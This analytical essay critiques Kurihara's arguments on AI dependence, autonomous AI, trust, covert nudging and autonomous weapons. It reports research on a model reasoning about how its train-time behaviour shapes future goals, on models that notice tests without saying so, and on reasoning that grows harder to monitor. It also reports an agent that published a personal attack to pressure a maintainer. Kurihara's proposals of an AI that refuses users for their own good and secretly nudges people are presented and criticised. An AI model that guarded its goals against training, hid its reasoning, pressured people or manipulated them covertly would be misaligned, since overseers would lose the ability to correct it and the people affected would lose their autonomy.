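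In all these texts, how much people gain from AI depends on their ability to connect (tsunagu nōryoku), Kurihara's term for joining distant ideas. It includes everyday abilities such as seeing a thing from more than one side and following the context of what someone says. He says children build it by playing in the sandpit, where they use all their senses, and by dealing with people they don't like, whom they could cut off online. He complains that parks and school playgrounds are now closed to children. For adults, he recommends novels and philosophy rather than business books.

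Kurihara believes that this ability is declining, especially among the young, and that giving tablets to primary school pupils may do more harm than good. He cites no measurements for either claim. Reading long texts plausibly makes people better at following them, but the link he draws between playing in a sandpit and innovation is conjecture. His manga story suggests another explanation. Makoto Tezuka had spent his life around manga and film, and Kurihara says that top creators have many seeds of ideas from their earlier work. Their advantage may come mostly from long experience in one field, which playing outdoors as a child wouldn't provide.

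### How dependence feeds itself

The fourth chapter's title asks whether you use AI or AI uses you. In the CISTEC article, Kurihara introduces his worry with older technology. Cars weakened people's legs, calculators weakened their arithmetic, and software that turns typed syllables into Chinese characters weakened their handwriting. People were still better off, because they could do more with the machines than without them.

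He thinks language models are different because the first jobs people gave them were summarising long documents and writing up minutes. These jobs require thinking, because someone has to understand a long text and work out what several opinions have in common. People who stop doing this get worse at it and need the AI more, until they leave everything to it. Kurihara calls this outcome self-evident. He expects a small group to create value with AI while most people come to depend on it to some degree. In his 2026 note for Keio, he adds that concern about dependence among the young has been growing since 2025.

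When Kurihara discussed the economy, he was glad to hand summarising over to AI. That is consistent with his concern about lost skills only if people who no longer read the documents can still tell a good summary from a bad one, which is one of the skills he expects them to lose.

Kurihara illustrates where dependence leads with Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. By his account, it analysed data on tens of thousands of residents and listed those who were probably members of Hamas or other armed groups. At first people checked each name. But the system produced a huge number of names every day and was fairly accurate, so the military relied on it more and more and stopped checking. Kurihara says this may have increased civilian deaths from mistaken strikes.

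The main public account, by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* (2024), relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the officers' account is right, Lavender is a grave example of misplaced trust but not of Kurihara's loop, because nothing in the account suggests that the officers had lost the skill to check a name. They had too many names and too little time, which better training wouldn't have changed.

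Studies of students and doctors come closer to what he has in mind. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school different help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those with only their books and notes, but scored 17% lower than that group in a later exam without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found something similar among experienced doctors. After four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel, doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed as well.

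By contrast, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as in a good class, and in less time. These studies address only the first half of Kurihara's loop, in which using AI weakens skill. They didn't test whether people whose skills had weakened then used AI more often, so the loop is less self-evident than he thinks.

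The Turkish experiment also included a second chatbot, which gave pupils teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. Pupils who used it did 127% better in practice than those without AI, and about as well in the exam. A chatbot like this could serve as one of the brakes that Kurihara wants in education.

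## Kurihara's case for autonomous AI, against both hype and fear

In his 2024 article, Kurihara blames lack of experience for two vague beliefs, that AI is dangerous and that generative AI can do everything. He finds both among people who have never really used AI and go by what others say. Inexperience explains the first belief better than the second, because the people he describes as dependent on AI use it constantly and still trust it too much.

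In his 2021 article on fears of AI, Kurihara also blames the name "artificial intelligence". Engineers who build an artificial satellite or an artificial heart-lung machine know what they are copying and how it works. Nobody has an agreed account of intelligence, so people imagine it from what they have seen in films.

### Which fears he takes seriously

Kurihara is least patient with the fear that AI will take people's jobs. He argues that the person using AI as a tool takes the job, not the AI itself. He thinks machines should do the work they do better, though he grants that sudden change causes harm that societies must deal with, as it did when the Luddites smashed textile machines. His argument rightly holds people responsible, but it is little comfort to a clerk who is out of work either way. In late 2024, he told FRIDAY DIGITAL that office workers were now the ones losing their jobs,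 and that judges might as well be AI if they only had to follow precedent.

He also traces bias to people. Developers can build it in deliberately, the workers who label training data can introduce it, and the data can contain it from the start. He considers the last kind the hardest to remove. Everyone has slight biases, and training on a huge amount of human material concentrates them, much as distilling concentrates alcohol. His slides from November 2020 mention a recruitment system that Amazon abandoned because it marked women down. He doubts that training without any bias is possible, since people disagree about what is neutral.

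Fear of AI that imitates the dead became topical in Japan at the end of 2019, when the broadcaster NHK put a computer-generated Hibari Misora, a famous singer who died in 1989, on its New Year's Eve show. Kurihara attributes most of the hostile reaction to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human. A recreated Salvador Dalí in an American museum didn't bother him at all, because the imitation was good enough. His explanation doesn't address the objection that Misora never agreed to perform. The 2020 slides come closer to addressing it, with a suggestion that people could declare in advance whether others may use their data. Kurihara had a stake in the question, because he had just helped make a new manga in a dead artist's style.

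He worries much more about what happens when many simple programs interact. Suppose that nearly all share-trading programs sell when a price drops fast enough, and that a few also sell when Twitter fills up with words like "terrorism". A burst of alarming posts sets off the few, their sales push the price down, and the fall sets off the others. The market crashes within moments, in what traders call a flash crash, even though each program did what its designer intended. Tool-type AI can therefore get out of control without any will of its own, and Kurihara points out that a swarm of armed drones could do the same.

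The other fear he fully shares is of autonomous weapons. He also worries that working with a biased AI might gradually distort how people create without their noticing, a risk few people were discussing in 2021. In the 2020 slides, he asks whether such an AI could steer people's thinking, and whether that would be close to subliminal influence.

### An AI that rewrites its purpose

His gravest warning is that an AI able to rewrite its own purpose might escape human control completely. The 2024 article gives this warning, but also says that letting AI evolve in unexpected directions might produce innovations nobody can imagine. In the 2025 slides, his technical worries still include how to give AI a purpose it cannot alter and, more basically, how to set that purpose in the first place.

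Kurihara seems to picture the purpose as an order stored inside the machine, which is safe as long as nothing overwrites it. Any goals a language model gets from training are instead spread across billions of numbers, and every further round of training can shift them. Developers train the model partly by rewarding some of its behaviour, which makes similar behaviour more likely later. A model could therefore influence its own future goals by how it behaves during training.

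Researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research were reading transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, when they noticed it reasoning about how its actions would shape later models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely, and took this into account when choosing what to do. The tests mentioned neither training nor future models, and nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning.

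The model appeared to believe that its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and pursue them after release. Their best guess is that the habit developed as the model tried to earn rewards. The transcripts are evidence that a model can think this way unprompted, not that GLM-5.3 resisted correction.

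This danger is almost the reverse of Kurihara's. He fears an AI that changes the purpose people gave it, whereas such a model would keep a purpose that people wanted to change. Making the purpose unalterable would help with his problem but worsen the other, because a designer's mistake would then be permanent. Developers need a purpose that they can change and the AI can't, but Kurihara asks only that the AI be unable to change it.

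### The argument for handing over decisions

In spite of this risk, Kurihara wants people to build autonomous AI because he doubts that they can manage without it. The argument in his 2024 article runs roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a society and what is good for each of its members often conflict.
2. People judge from their own position as individuals, and so do the politicians who decide on their behalf.
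3. People may therefore be unable to solve problems such as war and climate change unaided.
4. An autonomous AI with the purpose of preserving society could propose drastic measures that people would not.
5. People would accept its proposals if they had come to trust it.
6. They should therefore develop such an AI and, in time, leave some difficult decisions to it.

Kurihara illustrates the conflict with Tesla. He says the company kept selling cars after accidents involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, never formally apologised, because Musk believed the system made society safer overall. Waiting until Autopilot was nearly perfect would have spared its victims but, if Musk was right, led to more deaths elsewhere. His claim remains very uncertain, because Tesla's safety figures compare Autopilot, which drivers use mostly on motorways, with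 ordinary driving on all kinds of road.

He also compares society to a body. A surgeon can't save a patient without killing some cells, and the body takes priority because all its cells die if it does. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a person hit by a car, unlike a cell, has a life of their own to lose. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that it treats gains and losses to different people as if they all fell to one person.

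Kurihara, a director of a research subsidiary of the electronics company Omron, has made much the same complaint himself in an essay connected with the company, *人と AIとの共生創発がもたらす Humanity2.0* ("Humanity 2.0, brought about by symbiosis between people and AI"). He calls society a label for something without substance that emerges from what people do, and warns that thinking in terms of society makes individuals harder to see. The 2024 article does say that AI should consider individuals' interests, but adds that it is hard to decide how much those interests should count.

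In support of the second premise, Kurihara argues that before the internet, only a few rulers could see what was happening to society as a whole. Now everyone can see it and try to influence it, while still living as an individual. A television report on a war between states is followed by film of one family's ruined home, and viewers no longer know whether to judge at the scale of states or of families. A leader who decided to sacrifice many people for the whole would find it nearly impossible to get the policy adopted.

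This is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't establish that people can't solve global problems. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. The world also already has bold proposals on climate change. Economists have for decades recommended taxing carbon, but it has been hard to get voters and rival governments to bear the cost. Another proposal would help only if people were more willing to accept it from an AI than from economists, so the argument depends almost entirely on the fifth premise.

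### Trust and the child who wants juice

People trust a tool when it works accurately. Kurihara thinks they will need to trust autonomous AI in a different way, by believing that it won't exploit them even if it sometimes refuses what they ask. He gives the example of a child who asks for juice in a park on a summer day. The child is in no danger from the heat, and the parent says no because too many sweet drinks are bad for children. A tool-type AI would fetch the juice, and people would stop using one that didn't. An autonomous AI might refuse as the parent does, and the child would have to believe that it was acting for the child's good.

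The example assumes that the AI serves its users' interests, which is what people would most need to find out. Children have good reason to trust most parents, who love them and are legally responsible for them. But a company may earn money from an AI that seems caring, and its users can't tell from a refusal whose interests the AI serves.

Kurihara imagines a future in which everyone carries their own AI partner, but an AI that is loyal to one person can still treat other people as obstacles. Anthropic (2026), in a review of how AI agents misbehave, describes a case in which a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind, though its owner might have had no reason to feel exploited.

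Kurihara expects trust to grow slowly, as people follow AI's advice on easy questions, then on harder ones, and find that the advice was good. People come to trust doctors the same way. This process works less well for the decisions that matter most to his argument, because a climate policy's results may take decades to appear and nobody will see what a different policy would have done. Good behaviour on easy questions is also weak evidence of trustworthiness if a model can tell when developers are testing it.

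### Explanations that need checking

Kurihara disagrees with the common view that AI must be transparent before anyone can trust it. He writes that nobody can follow how hundreds of billions of finely tuned numbers produce a decision, and that it wouldn't help much if they could. He wants the AI to give its reasons in a form that people understand. This is why he looks to causal reasoning, the ability to trace each step from a cause to a distant effect. His example is the Japanese proverb that when the wind blows, the bucket-maker profits, which makes sense only to someone who can fill in the steps between.

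Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have come to share his view of full transparency. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

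However, one reason for the change counts against relying on explanations. Developers can often catch a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey fears this will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

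*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool Anthropic built to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. The researchers trained one copy of a model to write the descriptions and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. When the researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

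Kurihara is right that people can use a decision without following every calculation behind it. But they still need a way to check that the reasons an AI gives are its real ones, and that requires looking inside the AI. He begins to address this in his 2021 article, where he notes that no engineer understands all the code of a modern operating system either, and that he expects people to depend on AI to monitor AI.

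### Free choice and the hidden Buddha

Kurihara prefers autonomous AI for hard decisions partly because a user's wishes can influence a tool's advice. But the designers of an autonomous AI choose its purpose, and he says the design will shape everything the AI later becomes. He doesn't say who should appoint the designers or what citizens could do if they disagreed about how much to sacrifice for society. The designers are also individuals, so the conflict between individuals and society would affect them too.

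Kurihara answers the charge that people who follow AI are under its control. He says people already follow instructions from their smartphones, even though smartphones are supposed to be tools. He argues that choosing to follow an AI one trusts is essentially different from being forced to. His 2026 article makes this argument harder to accept, because in it he predicts that most people will depend on AI as their own abilities decline. People who can no longer judge an AI's advice have less choice about whether to take it.

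He then adds an image that seems to contradict his whole answer. In the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, the Monkey King flies to what he thinks is the end of the world and finds great pillars. They turn out to be the Buddha's fingers, and he has never left the Buddha's palm. Kurihara thinks the Buddha's mistake was to reveal himself. If he had stayed hidden, people could have lived as they pleased while he quietly intervened to keep the world stable. Kurihara hopes that AI will one day watch over people in this way and influence them with nudges, small changes to a situation that alter what people do without forcing them. People might then solve global problems themselves or, as he admits, believe that they had.

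He might reply that people would first agree openly to let AI guide them and only then stop noticing the guidance. The arrangement would then be voluntary for those who agreed, but not for their children, and nobody can withdraw consent to something they don't know is happening. Secrecy would also destroy the trust he relies on. People can't learn that AI deserves their trust if they credit themselves with its good results, and an AI that hides its decisions can't explain them. Kurihara knows that propaganda and subliminal messages are nudging put to bad use, and he raised the same worry about AI in 2020, but the only protection he offers is that this AI would mean well.

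The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who made nudging famous, reject secret nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), they say that a government should not adopt any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Karen Yeung argues in *'Hypernudge'* (2017) that nudges based on large amounts of data are especially powerful because a system can keep adjusting them to each person, and a hidden Buddha would be an extreme case of such nudging.

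Secrecy may not be necessary. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care, with some choices preselected. The preselected choices still influenced people who had been told about them. One experiment with a hypothetical form can't settle how people would respond to an AI, but it gives Kurihara a better option than secrecy, which is to tell people they are being influenced.

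John Danaher (2016) objects to delegation even when it is open. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he argues that good results don't make a public decision legitimate if citizens can't understand or take part in how it was made. Jiro Kokuryo, a colleague of Kurihara's at Keio, takes a middle position in *人間観と社会をアップデートする* ("Updating society and our view of humanity"), a booklet from JST, Japan's science funding agency. He imagines people and machines acting together, rather than either making every decision alone. That fits the open half of Kurihara's proposal, in which AI suggests and people decide, but not his idea of AI as the Buddha.

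### Astro Boy, Doraemon and the "Christian world"

Kurihara expects Japan to accept autonomous robots first. In the FRIDAY DIGITAL interview, he says that in the "Christian world" people stand below God and technology exists to help people, so a robot that acts on its own meets resistance. He says the Japanese grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon as friends and live happily among yuru-kyara, the costumed mascots of towns and companies. He therefore thinks a grand experiment will take place in Japan.

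The contrast is familiar. Ueda and Kimura (2017), in *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会* ("A society where artificial intelligence and humans coexist"), contrasted Japanese anime with Hollywood films and wrote that Western Christian civilisation grants a mind only to humans. But cartoons are poor evidence of how people would treat a real robot. Kurihara himself doesn't see AI purely as a friend, since he goes on to compare a future in which AI does the tedious work with ancient Rome, where slaves did it and philosophy flourished.

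Surveys give him mixed support. Bartneck and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, surveyed 467 people in seven countries. Japanese participants were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, which is hard to explain by Christianity because both countries are mostly Christian. About half the participants came from online communities of robot-dog enthusiasts, so the sample didn't represent the countries' populations.

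In *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese university and an American one. The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots, but in tests of automatic associations, both groups linked pleasant things more strongly with humans than with robots.

Newer polling on AI seems to support Kurihara more. The Ipsos poll *Global Views on AI 2023* found that only about a quarter of people in Japan said AI products made them nervous, against more than 60% in the United States. But being calm about a product is very different from accepting a robot that may refuse an order, and none of these surveys asked about that. Japan may well prove a good testing ground, but there is little evidence that the reason would be cultural or religious.

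### Weapons and delegation without trust

In his work on weapons, Kurihara describes people handing decisions to AI whether or not they trust it. The autonomy scale in the 2025 slides runs from A to G, with the "Roomba type" at C and the "Terminator type" at E. Between them is C′, a more versatile Roomba that switches between several purposes depending on the situation. It only follows its program, though it seems to have a will of its own.

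Three more types are groups of weapons. Type D consists of several C weapons working together, and D′ of several C′ weapons. A group may be unpredictable even when each weapon in it is predictable, as in a flash crash, and this risk is greater with D′. Kurihara calls type F, a group of Terminators, unrealistic and beyond human control. He also wonders whether anyone would use a weapon without a guarantee of complete control. A note added to the 2025 version says events have regrettably followed the scale as he expected.

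In the slides, Kurihara then explains why armies might accept less control. If the enemy lets AI decide, an army has to respond immediately, and people are slower than AI and make more mistakes. Strict rules would make a weapon less adaptable, and the more adaptable side has the advantage. Commanders would therefore give only broad orders and let the machine decide when to fire, though Kurihara still insists that it must explain its decisions to people. Besides the behaviour of groups and the problem of fixing a purpose, he worries about what a weapon that learns in order to win might eventually become.

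In this sequence, each side delegates decisions because it expects the other to, and trust plays no part. Competing companies or governments could do the same with decisions unrelated to war. In 2021 Kurihara called it unspeakable that a machine should take a human life, even by the standards of war, and said that preventing it would test human wisdom. In his 2025 slides, he treats such killing as where things are heading. He ends by asking himself and other academics about research with both civilian and military uses, and his answer so far is that awareness of the problem alone changes nothing.
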